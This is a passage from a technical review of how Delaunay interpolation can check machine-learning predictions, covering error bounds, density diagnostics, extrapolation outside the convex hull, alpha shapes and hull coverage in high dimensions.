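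In the undecided cases, either prediction may be the bad one. Lux and colleagues compared eight methods on 5,562 card transactions with 28 input variables. A neural network came closest to the true amount for 80% of the transactions and the Delaunay interpolant for the other 20%. A user who always trusted the network because it was better overall would have chosen the worse prediction for that 20%, and could not have identified those transactions from the size of the disagreement alone.

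### When nobody knows the curvature limit

For a slow simulation or an experiment, γ, the limit on how fast the gradient can change, is usually unknown. The training data can only give a lower bound on it.

Chang and colleagues replace the bound with an estimate that a program can calculate. They start from a simplified version of the bound, in which h, the largest diameter of any simplex in the triangulation, takes the place of the individual distances. They then make two substitutions:

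estimate = γ̂h²/2 + √d · γ̂kh²/(2σ̂)

The estimated constant γ̂ is the largest three-point divided difference among the simplex's corners. A divided difference compares the slopes between pairs of points and divides by a distance, a standard way to approximate a second derivative. The other substitute, σ̂, is the average of all the singular values of the edge matrix instead of the smallest. The reasoning behind these substitutes is that the greatest curvature over the whole input space may not be typical of the region around the query, and that the gradient rarely changes most in exactly the direction where the edges give the least information.

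The simplified version is much looser than the original bound. In triangle ABC, h² is 2, so even with the correct γ it gives about 4.83, nearly 13 times the true error of 0.375. A program that finds only one simplex also cannot determine the largest diameter in the whole triangulation, so it would naturally use the diameter of that simplex instead.

Chang and colleagues warn that the estimate is no longer a worst-case bound, so the true error can exceed it. For a query inside the simplex, this can happen only if γ̂ is smaller than the true γ there. Averaging the singular values does not cause it, because no corner can be farther from the query than the simplex's diameter, so the averaged-distance bound is at most γh²/2, the estimate's first term.

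Estimating γ̂ is difficult because a plane passes exactly through any d+1 corner outputs, so those outputs alone contain no information about curvature. For example, the functions x² + y² and x + y both equal 0, 1 and 1 at A, B and C. Any formula that uses only the corners gives the same γ̂ for both functions, although the correct value is 2 for the first and 0 for the second.

The estimate can also be zero when the error is large. The function sin²(πx) is zero at all three corners of ABC, so every divided difference is zero too. At (0.25, 0.25) the function equals 0.5, but the interpolant equals 0. This example is made up, but real outputs that rise and fall between the training inputs could cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

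It would make sense to estimate γ from the training inputs around the simplex as well as those at its corners. In the four-point example, the change of slope across edge BC is enough to rule out x + y. Engineers may also have a physical reason for a limit on γ. If they trust that limit, they would do better to use the averaged-distance bound directly, because it is tighter than the estimate and is still a guarantee.

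### Tests on a function with known values

To find out how the estimate behaves, Chang and colleagues ran it on an artificial function whose true values they could calculate. With z_j standing for the j-th input minus 0.5, the function is

f(x) = ½ [ (z₁² + … + z_d²)/d − cos(2πωz₁) × … × cos(2πωz_d) ]

The setting ω controls how much the function varies. The function is a smooth bowl when ω is 0, and it also has ripples when ω is 1, with two full periods along each input. All inputs run from −1 to 1.

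The main tests used five input variables and between 256 and 16,384 training inputs, spread evenly using a Sobol sequence, a standard sampling method. Each query inside the hull was a random point at a distance of 0.1 from the centre. Each result is an average over five random seeds.

Inside the hull, the estimate was roughly 10 to 100 times the interpolant's true error for both the smooth and the rippled function. In the plotted averages, it never fell below the true error, even for queries outside the hull, where the formula has an extra term. The same study's Gaussian-process estimate sometimes fell far below the true error on the rippled function.

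This result is encouraging, but the test is narrow. Each average seems to come from only five queries, all near the centre of an evenly sampled box, where thin simplices and sparse regions should be less of a problem than near the edges. The average estimate can also stay above the true error even if some individual estimates are too low.

Adding data did not improve the estimate. Going from 256 to 16,384 training inputs in five dimensions shortens the average spacing by a factor of about 2.3, so the error of an interpolant that converges quadratically should fall about fivefold. Chang and colleagues suggest that a user could therefore compute the estimate from a sample of the data and apply it to the full set. But the result may instead mean that the estimate does not reflect the benefit of extra data, which is one of the main things a checker should detect. One likely cause is that the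 divided differences partly measure steepness. The slopes along two edges in different directions differ even for a plane, and dividing that difference by shorter distances makes γ̂ grow as the simplices shrink.

With the number of training inputs fixed at 8,192, the true error levelled off as the number of input variables rose to 20, while the estimated error kept increasing.

Another test shrank the ranges of some inputs, with the fifth variable's range reduced to about a thousandth of the first's in the most extreme setting. The interpolant's true error hardly changed, but rescaling the variables beforehand made the error estimate about ten times smaller for queries inside the hull. Stretching an axis can change which training inputs form the simplex, although Chang and colleagues say the interpolant does not depend on scaling. The stable error is therefore better seen as a result for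 this function than as a property of Delaunay triangulations.

For each problem, they also trained 100 networks of rectified linear units, each with three hidden layers of 100 units, and kept the one that did best on validation data. Its errors were similar to the interpolant's. Such a network is also made of linear pieces, so the two may well make similar mistakes between training inputs. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two methods that fit functions of different shapes.

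With an estimate this large, the two-sided bound cannot detect the network's ordinary errors. If the network and the interpolant each have an error of size e, they can disagree by at most 2e, but the estimate is between 10e and 100e. The disagreement minus the estimate is therefore always negative. For the check to detect an error, the network would have to be wrong by at least nine times the interpolant's error, and perhaps by a hundred times. The estimate might still help catch gross failures, such as a network that swings wildly between training inputs, but these tests did not measure how often it would.

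### The Delaunay loss

Comparing a network with the interpolant can also help before deployment. *Measuring the Interpolation Quality of Trained Neural Networks*, from Gillette's feasibility study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, introduces the Delaunay loss, a number that is smaller when a trained network behaves more like a standard interpolation method.

The research code handled data with up to 50 dimensions and tens of thousands of points, including reduced versions of the MNIST images of handwritten digits. Gillette lists a geometric test for adversarial examples as one possible use that the project had not yet explored.

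A user could compare several networks that fit the training data equally well and look more closely at one with an unusually high loss, since its predictions may swing up and down between training inputs. But even a perfect model can disagree with the interpolant, so a low loss doesn't always mean an accurate model. If the true function is x² + y², a perfect model's average disagreement is 1/3 over triangle ABC and 1/300 over the same triangle with sides a tenth as long. The loss therefore becomes a better guide to accuracy as the training data get denser, and it helps to know whether they are dense enough.

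### Testing whether the data are dense enough

*The Delaunay Density Diagnostic* (Gillette and Kur, 2022) presents a test of data density that does not require γ. The bound scales with the square of the spacing between training inputs, so if the data are dense enough to follow a smooth function, dividing the spacing by b should divide the interpolation error by about b².

The test starts with a small random set of training inputs and calculates the interpolant at a fixed set of queries. It then adds enough inputs to reduce the average spacing by the factor b, which in d dimensions means multiplying their number by roughly b^d. It recalculates the interpolant at the same queries and records the root-mean-square change. After another round it has two successive changes to compare:

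rate = log_b (previous change / latest change)

With b = 1.2, changes of 0.036 and then 0.025 have a ratio of 1.44, which is 1.2², so the rate is 2. A rate near 2 indicates that the data resolve the function's features. If the outputs are pure noise, each new set of inputs changes the interpolant about as much as the last, so the ratio is 1 and the rate is 0. A second version of the test compares the gradients of successive interpolants, and its expected rates are 1 when the features are resolved and −1 for noise.

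To use the test on an existing data set, the user shuffles the data, starts with a small part and adds the rest in stages. Repeating this with different shuffles shows how much the rate depends on the order. The user doesn't need to collect new data or train a neural network.

Gillette and Kur first tried functions of two variables, with 100 random trials for each and up to about 174,000 training inputs. Random numbers consistently gave a rate of about 0. They also used the Griewank function, a broad shallow bowl covered in small ripples. On a square from −10 to 10 in each variable, the rate reached 2 only when the training inputs were close enough together to capture the ripples. On a square a hundred times wider, the bowl dominated the ripples and the rate was consistently about 2.

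The rate can be close to 2 even when the data miss some of a function's features. The Ackley function, another rippled bowl, has ripples that repeat about once per unit. The rate indicated that the data resolved these ripples once the average spacing was below about 0.1. But it was also close to 2 when the spacing was above 5, far too coarse to detect any ripples, because the interpolant was then following the bowl. A good rate therefore shows that the data capture the function's largest variations at that spacing, but smaller features such as ripples could still lie between the training inputs and cause errors about as large as the ripples' height. A user who needs more accuracy than that cannot rely on the rate alone.

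They then tested 10,000 points chosen at random from twenty million laser measurements of height in the San Bernardino Mountains in California. The rate was closer to that of noise at the finest spacing and rose towards 2 at coarser ones. The sample captured the shape of the mountains moderately well, but individual trees registered as noise. Gillette and Kur recommend regression or smoothing for data like these. An interpolant that passed through every treetop would be a poor reference for checking a model of the terrain.

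The fusion simulations they tested are closer to a typical surrogate modeling problem. They used two data sets from HYDRA, a Livermore physics code, one that included fusion reactions heating the fuel and one that didn't. They kept the five most important of eight inputs and merged near-duplicates, which left about 13,000 points in each set. The rate got close to 2 only when they used all of the data. The data were therefore just about dense enough, and training on fewer points would have risked mistaking real features for noise.

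That result applies to the middle of the data, because Gillette and Kur placed the queries between the 25th and 75th percentiles of each input to keep them inside the convex hull. If the five inputs were independent, only about 3% of the points would fall in that central box. The training inputs clustered towards the mean and were sparser outside the box, so a good rate in the centre doesn't justify relaxing the check on queries near the edge.

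Gillette and Kur put the practical limit at about ten input variables. The test also assumes fairly even sampling, since otherwise the rate reflects both the function's features and the gaps in the data. It can be too strict when some inputs do not matter. If a function depends on only two of its four inputs, the test may require roughly the square of the number of points needed by a model that can ignore the other two. It also gives the same result for noise and for ripples too fine for the data to capture, though repeating measurements at the same input can distinguish them.

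### When the outputs are class labels

None of the error bounds applies directly to a classifier. A class label jumps at the boundary between classes, so it has no gradient there and no finite γ. The corners of the simplex still provide some evidence, but it is weaker.

If all the corners have the same label and the classifier gives the query a different one, the prediction is worth checking. The classifier may still be right, because a small region of another class can lie inside the simplex without touching any corner. Such a region can also exist when the corners and the classifier all agree, which is more worrying in a large simplex than in a small one.

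If all the corners of a simplex belong to the same class, and the inputs in that class form a convex region, then every point in the simplex belongs to that class too. Safe designs form a convex region, for example, if safety only requires a weighted sum of the inputs to stay below some limit. For most classifiers, such as those that recognise objects in photographs, nobody could justify assuming that the classes are convex.

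If the corners of a simplex have different labels, a class boundary passes through it, unless one of the labels is wrong. The labels alone do not determine which side of the boundary the query is on, but a vote that counts each corner's label by its barycentric weight can serve as an estimate. If A belongs to one class and B and C to another, the vote at (0.25, 0.25) is tied at 0.5 each. Such a query is a good candidate for a flag even if the classifier reports high confidence.

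Requiring all the corners to agree becomes impractical as the number of input variables grows. Suppose 5% of the training labels are wrong, at random, and the query is deep inside one class. With two input variables, all three corners have the correct label about 86% of the time. With 20, all 21 corners are correct only about 34% of the time, so a checker that flagged every disagreement would flag most of these easy queries. A more sensible checker would flag a query only when the total weight of the disagreeing corners exceeds a set limit.

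Voting by weight has some theoretical support. Chang and colleagues cite a result that, even with noisy labels, the error rate of a classifier based on Delaunay interpolation approaches the Bayes risk in high dimensions. The Bayes risk is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on that problem. The result applies to the average over many queries, so it does not guarantee that any single label is correct.

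Applying the error bound to the classifier's scores would not solve the problem. The training data contain labels, not true class probabilities, so the only scores available at the corners are the network's own. The comparison would measure how much those scores bend between training inputs, and it would not flag a network whose scores were smooth and confident but wrong.

When the labels come from a measured quantity, such as the stress on a part that fails above some threshold, the user can interpolate that quantity and apply the bound to it. In the triangle shrunk tenfold, the true stress must lie between −0.00125 and 0.01125. If the part fails above 0.02, the bound proves that it is safe at that query, and a classifier that predicts failure there is wrong. Recording the quantity as well as the label therefore makes a later check much stronger, with almost no extra work.

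## Handling inputs outside the training data or in its gaps

The error bounds for a query depend on the simplex that contains it, and a query outside the convex hull has no such simplex. Every point in a simplex is a weighted average of its corners, so it lies inside the hull. In the four-point example, the training inputs are A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (0, 1) and D = (1.2, 1.2). The query (−0.3, 0.4) has weights in triangle ABC of 0.9 for A, −0.3 for B and 0.4 for C. Because B's weight is negative, the search crosses edge AC, but there are no training inputs on the other side.

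A checker can flag every query outside the hull. This is the safest rule, but it treats a query just past the boundary the same as one far away, and the share of queries outside the hull grows quickly with the number of input variables. Alternatively, the checker can measure how far outside the hull each query is and flag only those beyond some limit.

### Projecting the query onto the hull

Projecting a query means replacing it with the nearest point of the hull, and the distance between the two points is the extrapolation residual. For the query (−0.3, 0.4), the nearest point is (0, 0.4), on edge AC, so the residual is 0.3. The interpolant at (0, 0.4) is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The true function, x² + y², is 0.25 at the query, so the prediction is 0.15 too high.

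Liu and Yin's learner would instead copy the output of the nearest training input, A, and predict 0. If the query moved above a height of 0.5, C would become the nearest and the prediction would jump to 1. Pourya and colleagues use projection because it avoids such jumps.

Finding the projection is a least-squares problem. The program assigns each training input a non-negative weight, with the weights summing to one, so that the weighted average of the inputs is as close as possible to the query. At most d of the weights need to be positive, but which ones is not known in advance, so a problem with 30,000 training inputs has 30,000 unknowns. Chang, Watson and colleagues (2024) report in *Remark on Algorithm 1012* that many available solvers frequently fail on problems of this size. They replaced the solver in DelaunaySparse with one that can handle them.

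By default, DelaunaySparse projects a query only if its residual is at most 10% of the diameter of the training data. Otherwise it returns an error code and no prediction. If the user sets the limit to zero, the program rejects every query outside the training data without computing a projection, which saves time. It returns residuals only on request, and a checker should request them, because a prediction with a residual of 9% is more suspect than one with a residual of 0.1%. Residuals also depend on how the user scaled the input variables.

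Similarly, an optimiser that searches a learned model for the best design may settle on an input where the model's error makes the design look better than it is. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces the idea of restricting a neural network to the hull of its training inputs back to Courrieu in 1994. It also describes an enlarged hull, for cases where the plain hull would exclude too much. If the added margin has the same width in every direction, the enlarged hull accepts any input whose residual, its distance from the plain hull, is no greater than that width.

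Another option is to collect training data that leave fewer queries outside the hull. *Design Strategies and Approximation Methods for High-Performance Computing Variability Management* (2022) warns that projection can perform badly far from the hull, and recommends adding training inputs until the hull covers the whole experimental region. If that region is a box, every corner must be a training input, which requires four inputs for two variables, 1,024 for 10 and about a million for 20.

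### The extended error bound

Chang and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on verifiable machine learning, extend the bound of Lux and colleagues to projected queries:

error ≤ γr²/2 + √d · γk²r/(2σ) + Lρ

Here ρ is the residual and L is the Lipschitz constant of the true function, the greatest rate at which its output can change. The first two terms are the earlier bound applied at the projection, so r is now the distance from the projection to the chosen corner. They bound the interpolant's error at the projection, and Lρ bounds how much the true function can change between the projection and the query.

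In the example, measuring from A gives r = 0.4 and k = σ = 1, and γ is 2, so the old terms are 0.16 and about 0.57. The slope of x² + y² is at most 1 between the projection and the query, which are 0.3 apart, so the new term is 1 × 0.3 and the total is about 1.03. Using the averaged-distance bound for the first part lowers the total to 0.54. The actual error is only 0.15, because the interpolant is 0.24 too high at the projection and the function's rise of 0.09 on the way to the query cancels part of that.

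The calculation used a slope limit, L, that we know only because we know the function. A user who doesn't know the function might estimate L as the steepest slope between any two training inputs, which is about 1.70, from A to D. For a query at (−3, 0.4), the residual is 3 and the bound is about 5.8. The projected prediction is still 0.4, but the true value is 9.16. The error of 8.76 exceeds the bound because the function gets steeper outside the hull.

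More training data inside the hull wouldn't show how the function behaves outside it. A function equal to x² + y² inside the hull could level off outside it or rise a hundred times faster, and the training outputs would be the same. If the curvature limit γ also holds outside the hull, it limits how quickly the slope can grow there, but this can't be confirmed from outputs recorded inside. The limit has to come from knowledge of the problem, such as a physical law. Without that knowledge, the residual is still a useful distance, but multiplying it by a guessed slope doesn't give an error bound.

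### Tests outside the hull

In the artificial tests described earlier, Chang and colleagues also chose random queries at a distance of 2 from the centre of the box, whose inputs ran from −1 to 1. With five input variables, the computable error estimate for these queries was at least 1,000 times the true error, for both the smooth and rippled functions. Inside the hull, it was 10 to 100 times the true error.

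An estimate that large is little help in deciding which outside queries to accept. If the interpolant is wrong by 0.01, an estimate of 10 or more will still exceed almost any tolerance, so a checker that required estimates below the tolerance would flag nearly everything outside the hull. Flagging every outside query would have much the same effect and take less computation. The large, thin simplices at the edge of the hull probably cause part of the overestimate.

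These queries were not very remote. The root-mean-square distance from such a point to the five-dimensional box is about 0.53, or 12% of the box's diagonal, which is close to DelaunaySparse's default limit for extrapolation. Chang and colleagues describe these points as always outside the box, but a few are inside, because the box's corners are farther from its center (2.24 with five variables) than the points are. With 20 variables, the most they tested, more than half of the points are inside, so it is less clear that the results for many variables are about extrapolation.

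A small residual doesn't guarantee a small error. *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (2026) tests two surrogate models of the airflow around pointed vehicle noses, each nose described by a single shape factor. Each test leaves out one shape from one of two families and predicts it from the rest of that family. When the missing shape lay between others, both models had errors of at most 5.59% on every quantity. When it was the first or last in its family, one of the models, a smooth cubic interpolation, had an average pressure error of 106%.

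Only four cases fell outside the hull, and their median error was 23%. One case accounted for 88% of the total error, so its own error was about 374%. The larger family had 20 evenly spaced shapes, so leaving out an end shape took the model only about 6% beyond the range of the rest. The other model, a neural network, was less accurate than the interpolation inside the hull but more accurate outside it. Users therefore can't tell from tests inside the hull which model to trust outside it.

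### What different models do far from the data

A regression network of rectified linear units divides the input space into polytopes and is linear on each one. Along a straight line leading away from the training data, its output changes at a constant rate once the line has entered the last polytope it crosses. If a network matched the interpolant's slope in triangle BCD and kept that slope out to (10, 10), it would predict about 26.5 there, while the true value is 200.

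The same straight-line growth in a classifier's scores produces the high confidence in Hein and colleagues' theorem. Suppose the gap between two classes' scores grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. Once the gap is 5, the confidence is 0.993, and after another ten units it is 0.99995. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, doesn't prevent this. If the scores are divided by 10, the confidence reaches the same level at ten times the distance.

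For comparison, a two-class radial-basis network might have units that respond as e^(−r²) at distance r from a training input, and weights for the two classes that differ by 10 in total. The formula in the same paper then gives each class a confidence within 0.01 of 0.5 once the query is about 2.5 units from every training input.

Developers can also change the classifier. Hein and colleagues trained networks on noise images as well as real ones, penalising confidence on the noise. The networks were still confident on some images close to the noise, so they also searched around each noise image for the one that made the network most confident, and penalised confidence on that image too. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class and proves that it dominates the original classes far from the data. Both methods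 require access to the training process.

A thin-plate spline is a smooth interpolant that combines a linear trend with one curved function centred on each training input. These functions grow without limit away from their centres, and Chang and colleagues warn that the prediction can therefore diverge. In the usual form of the method, however, constraints on the functions' weights cancel the fastest growth, so the prediction roughly follows the linear trend far from the training inputs.

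A Gaussian process of the kind they tested has the opposite tendency, because the influence of each training input fades with distance. Far from the data, its prediction returns to the average of the training outputs, and its stated uncertainty rises only until it reaches the overall spread of those outputs. In the four-point example, the average is 1.22 and two standard deviations are about 2.1, so at (10, 10) the model would give a range of roughly −0.9 to 3.3, although the true value is 200. On the rippled function, the Gaussian process's error outside the hull increased with the number of training inputs. Chang and colleagues attribute this to each input's influence reaching less far.

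They also compared these models in their airfoil case study, with each image compressed into four numbers. Only 46% of the test airfoils fell inside the hull of the training data. The table gives relative errors in the lift-to-drag ratio. The errors outside the hull are calculated from the reported errors for the whole test set and for the airfoils inside the hull.

| Model | Average error inside the hull | Average error outside the hull |
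|---|---|---|
| Delaunay interpolant with projection | 0.20 | about 0.22 |
| Network of rectified linear units | 0.19 | about 0.23 |
| Thin-plate spline | 0.18 | about 0.27 |
| Gaussian process | 0.19 | about 32 |

Flagging every query outside the hull of the training data would have saved a user of the Gaussian process from disastrous errors. For the neural network, it would have flagged 54% of the predictions, which were only slightly worse than the rest. However, much of the error came from poor compression of the test images, which may have hidden some of the effect of being outside the hull.

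The Gaussian process reported low uncertainty here, although it should report high uncertainty far from the data. Its error bound averaged 0.01 over the whole test set, while its actual error averaged 17.38. This may be because the fitted model assumed that each training input's influence reached very far, so queries outside the hull still counted as near. A user who relied on the model's uncertainty would have missed the failure, but checking whether queries fell outside the hull would have caught it.

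### Gaps inside the hull

A query can also be far from all the training data and still have a residual of zero. Suppose the training inputs form two dense clusters, each a square grid with a spacing of 0.1. The first runs from x = −1 to x = 0, and the second from x = 10 to x = 11. The second is shifted up by 0.05, so its rows fall between those of the first. The hull covers both clusters and the empty space between them.

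The query (5, 0.45), halfway across the gap, lies in the Delaunay triangle with corners (0, 0.4), (0, 0.5) and (10, 0.45), which is 10 units long and 0.1 wide. The weights on these corners are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the true function is x² + y², the interpolant at the query is about 50.2, while the true value is about 25.2. In any triangle within a cluster, the interpolant is wrong by at most 0.005.

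Real data sets often have gaps like this. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020) compares the convex hull with another boundary method on eight case studies. The hull covered holes and the spaces between separate clusters, so it overestimated the region where a model had supporting data. The problem also affects hulls drawn around a selected part of the data. *Identification of High-Reliability Regions of Machine Learning Predictions Based on Materials Chemistry* draws a hull around materials whose properties the model predicted accurately, to mark where its predictions are reliable. Such a hull excludes known failures at the edges but can still cover a gap between two groups of accurately predicted materials.

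### Limits on edge length and circumradius

Once the search has found the long triangle, it is easy to detect. The checker can flag any query whose simplex exceeds a limit on either its longest edge or its circumradius, the radius of the sphere through its corners. In the example, the long triangle has a longest edge of about 10 and a circumradius of about 5, while triangles within a cluster have edges of at most 0.14 and a circumradius of 0.07. A limit between these values on either measure would flag queries in the gap and accept those in the clusters.

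If the user knows the curvature limit γ, both rules also bound the interpolation error. The averaged squared distance from a query to the corners of the simplex containing it is at most the square of the circumradius and, in the plane, at most a third of the square of the longest edge. With γ = 2 and an error tolerance of 0.05, the interpolant is accurate enough in any triangle with a circumradius below about 0.22 or a longest edge below about 0.39.

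Limits on circumradius and on edge length differ most for thin triangles. The earlier example, with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.01), has a longest edge of 1 but a circumradius of about 12.5. A circumradius limit of 1 would flag every query in it, though for γ = 2 the interpolant's error there is at most 0.25. In the plane, thin triangles are common along the boundary of the hull, so a circumradius limit raises many of its false alarms there, and a limit on edge length avoids these alarms.

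Both rules flag the whole simplex, however close the query is to a corner. For example, they flag the query (0.01, 0.45) because it lies in the long triangle, even though it is only about 0.05 from two training inputs in the first cluster and a model might well be accurate there. The averaged squared distance is about 0.10 at this query and 25 in the middle of the gap, so a limit on this average can distinguish the two cases.

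A strict limit also raises false alarms where there is no gap, because randomly placed points are not evenly spaced. If points are scattered uniformly over the plane and the average spacing is the square root of the area per point, about 39% of random queries land in a triangle whose circumradius exceeds that spacing. A limit of 1.5 times the spacing flags about 3% of queries, and a limit of twice the spacing flags about 0.03%. Looser limits miss more small gaps, and users can choose between limits with held-out data.

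### Alpha shapes

Removing every Delaunay simplex whose circumradius exceeds a limit, alpha, leaves a shape that follows the data more closely than the convex hull does. This is essentially an alpha shape. The full definition also keeps some isolated edges and points, but these have no volume and so hardly matter to a checker. *Three-dimensional alpha shapes* credits the original definition, for points in the plane, to Edelsbrunner, Kirkpatrick and Seidel. In the example with two clusters, an alpha of 1 removes the long triangles between them and leaves two separate pieces. As alpha grows, the shape eventually becomes the convex hull.

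*The R Package alphahull* reports that Devroye and Wise proposed in 1980 to detect abnormal behaviour in a system, plant or machine by flagging whatever falls outside an estimate of the training support. They estimated the support by smoothing the sample and did not assume that the support was convex.

A checker can test whether a query is in the alpha shape without building the whole shape. Once DelaunaySparse has found the simplex containing the query, the checker needs only that simplex's circumradius.

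Users of ready-made alpha-shape software need to check how it defines alpha and whether it allows holes in the shape. In locan, a Python package for analysing point data, alpha is a distance and larger values give a looser shape, but other definitions use the reciprocal of the radius, so larger values give a tighter one. The database function documented in Crunchy Data's *ST_AlphaShape* returns a shape without holes by default. With that setting, a query in the middle of a ring of training inputs would count as inside the shape, even though it lies in a gap in the data.

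A single alpha works poorly when the density of the data varies. Suppose an engineer ran simulations on a grid, spaced 0.1 apart near the usual operating point and 1 apart elsewhere. The circumradius is about 0.07 in the dense part and 0.71 in the sparse part. An alpha of 0.2 flags every query in the sparse part, even if the function is almost linear there and the model is accurate. An alpha of 0.8 accepts the sparse part but also a hole 1 unit wide in the dense part, where the function may vary much more. Setting a different limit for each part would help only if the user has reason to think the function is smoother where the data are sparse.

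The other boundary method in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training inputs without a triangulation. This boundary excluded the holes in the data and the spaces between clusters, along with some sparsely populated regions. The chosen setting lets the method place up to about 3% of the training inputs outside the boundary. Some of these inputs may be bad measurements, but a rare, correctly measured operating condition outside the boundary would be flagged too, even if the model had learned it well.

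## Deciding whether there are too many input dimensions

Limits on the residual, edge length or circumradius help only if most ordinary queries pass them. With dozens of input variables, nearly every query may fall outside the convex hull, including queries the model handles well. A rule that flags everything gives the user no information, so it helps to check how many ordinary queries fall inside the hull before relying on it.

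### Why the hull covers less of the space

A query is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training input in at least one direction, which can be a single variable or a weighted combination of several. Suppose the query and 1,000 training inputs come from the same continuous distribution. The chance that the query falls outside the observed range of a given variable is 2 in 1,001, or about 0.2%. With 100 independent variables, the chance that it falls outside at least one range is about 18%. The chance that it falls outside the hull is higher still, because it can also be more extreme than every training input in a weighted combination of variables.

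If n training inputs lie in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, their convex hull fills at most n/2^d of the ball's volume. A query inside the hull is a weighted average of training inputs, so at least one training input lies at least as far from the centre as the query does, measured along the query's direction. The query therefore lies in the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre to that training input. There are n of these smaller balls, and each has a radius of at most 1/2 and so at most 1/2^d of the original volume. For 16,384 training inputs, the limit is 1.6% in 20 dimensions and 0.0015% in 30.

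Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, state a theorem on the sample size needed, which they credit to Bárány and Füredi. If the query and N training inputs all come uniformly from a ball, then as d grows, the probability that the query is inside the hull tends to:

- 1 if N > 2^(d/2)/d
- 0 if N < 2^(d/2)/d

With 100 variables, it takes about 11 trillion training inputs before a new input is likely to fall inside their convex hull. "Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" concludes that in more than 100 dimensions, new inputs almost never fall inside the hull of any realistic data set.

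The conclusion holds for points like these, but the first line of the theorem can't be right as stated. In 50 dimensions the threshold is about 671,000 training inputs, and by the volume argument their hull fills less than a billionth of the ball. For a uniform query, the probability of landing inside is the expected share of the volume that the hull fills. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020), in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*, cite a result of Pivovarov's that filling most of a ball takes roughly d^(d/2) points. In 20 dimensions that is about 10 trillion, while the formula above gives 51. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (2018) also puts the requirement for a ball above exponential growth. (For a cube, exponential growth is enough.)

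The formula may actually describe when a random set first contains a point inside the hull of the others. That takes far fewer points than enclosing a new query, because any of the N points could be the one inside. This correction strengthens the case that high-dimensional queries fall outside the hull, but it makes the formula unsuitable for deciding how many training inputs to collect.

### Counts on artificial data and images

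Chang and colleagues measured how often uniform random queries in a box fell inside the convex hull of the training inputs, with 2, 5, 8 and 11 input variables. Each test used 1,024 queries and between 256 and 16,384 evenly spread training inputs. The share of queries inside the hull rose with more training inputs and fell quickly with more variables. With 16,384 training inputs in 11 dimensions, only about 30% of the queries were inside. Chang and colleagues suggest that collecting more data stops being a practical remedy at around eight variables, which seems right when each training input requires a simulation.

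Real inputs rarely fill a box evenly because their variables are usually related, but whether that helps depends on the form of the relationship. In Balestriero and colleagues' artificial tests, the amount of training data needed depended on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing the data. Adding variables made no difference when the data stayed in a four-dimensional subspace. But even data along a single curve required exponentially more training points to keep the same share of new points inside their convex hull if the curve bent through all the dimensions.

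A circle shows why curvature matters so much. If 1,000 training inputs are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, any new point on the circle is outside their hull, because the hull's edges cut straight across between neighbours. A rule that flags every point outside the hull would therefore flag all new points on the circle, even though none is more than about 0.000005 from the hull. A rule based on distance from the hull would flag none.

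Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, tested CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images and 3,072 pixel values per image. Every test image was outside the convex hull of the training images, and the same was true of the MNIST handwritten digits. Replacing the CIFAR-10 pixels with a trained network's last 64 features still left every test image outside the hull.

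Balestriero and colleagues varied the number of dimensions by cropping or shrinking images, and found that the percentage of test images inside the hull fell roughly exponentially as dimensions increased. They also compared features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with random weighted sums of the pixels. Each method produced 512 features, from which they picked 10, 20 or 30 at random. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull for these features.

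| Data set | Features | 10 picked | 20 picked | 30 picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | random sums | 83 | 12 | 0 |
| MNIST | trained network | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR | random sums | 89 | 41 | 15 |
| CIFAR | trained network | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet | random sums | 81 | 48 | 22 |
| ImageNet | trained network | 90 | 26 | 1 |

Dropping features can move a query into the hull but never out of it, so the share of queries inside can't be higher with all 512 features than with 30. On CIFAR and ImageNet, fewer images fell inside the hull with trained features than with random sums when 20 or more were used. Trained features are normally much better for classifying photographs, so a high share inside the hull doesn't indicate good features.

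### The dispute over interpolation

Balestriero and colleagues conclude from these counts that hull membership does not indicate how well a model generalises. Image models classify new images accurately, even though nearly all of those images are outside the hull. This is a good argument against the idea that networks succeed because new inputs fall between training inputs.

It is less informative about flags. If every query is outside, membership can't separate good predictions from bad ones, but it might when half the queries are inside. With 20 trained features, between 21% and 52% of the test images were inside, so the study could have compared error rates inside and outside, but it reports only the counts.

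Earlier the same year, Yousefzadeh argued that the hull is still worth considering, and measured how far outside it the test images are. The largest distance between two CIFAR-10 training images is 13,621 in pixel units, and the farthest test image is about 3,500 from the hull. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, report that the distances to the hull range from 1% to 27% of that diameter and average 10%.

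When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixel values, the test images were still outside the hull of the shuffled training images, but much farther away. The paper says the distance grew by orders of magnitude, which is impossible because the original average was about 1,400 and the whole pixel space is only about 14,100 across. Still, distance distinguished real photographs from scrambled ones, which hull membership alone did not.

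The difference between a test image and its projection onto the hull tended to involve the object in the picture. When Yousefzadeh and Mollick replaced the CIFAR-10 test images with their projections, a network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%, so projection removed much of the information the network needed. This is a problem for a checker that projects image queries and compares the model's answer with the training labels around the projection, because the projection may no longer show the same object clearly.

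Yousefzadeh's other argument concerns decision boundaries, the surfaces where a classifier switches from one class to another. Training fits these boundaries around the training inputs, but they continue outside the hull, where the data constrain them much less. In a two-variable example, Yousefzadeh trained three small networks in different ways. All three separated the training classes perfectly, but their boundaries differed outside the hull. In *Over-parameterization*, Yousefzadeh (2022) also proves that to control how a classifier divides the space outside the hull, its developer must give it more parameters than it needs to fit the training data.

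Accuracy on outside queries depends partly on choices that the training inputs don't determine, though a model may still be very accurate on them. Neither of Yousefzadeh's arguments shows that a classifier's mistakes are concentrated at large distances.

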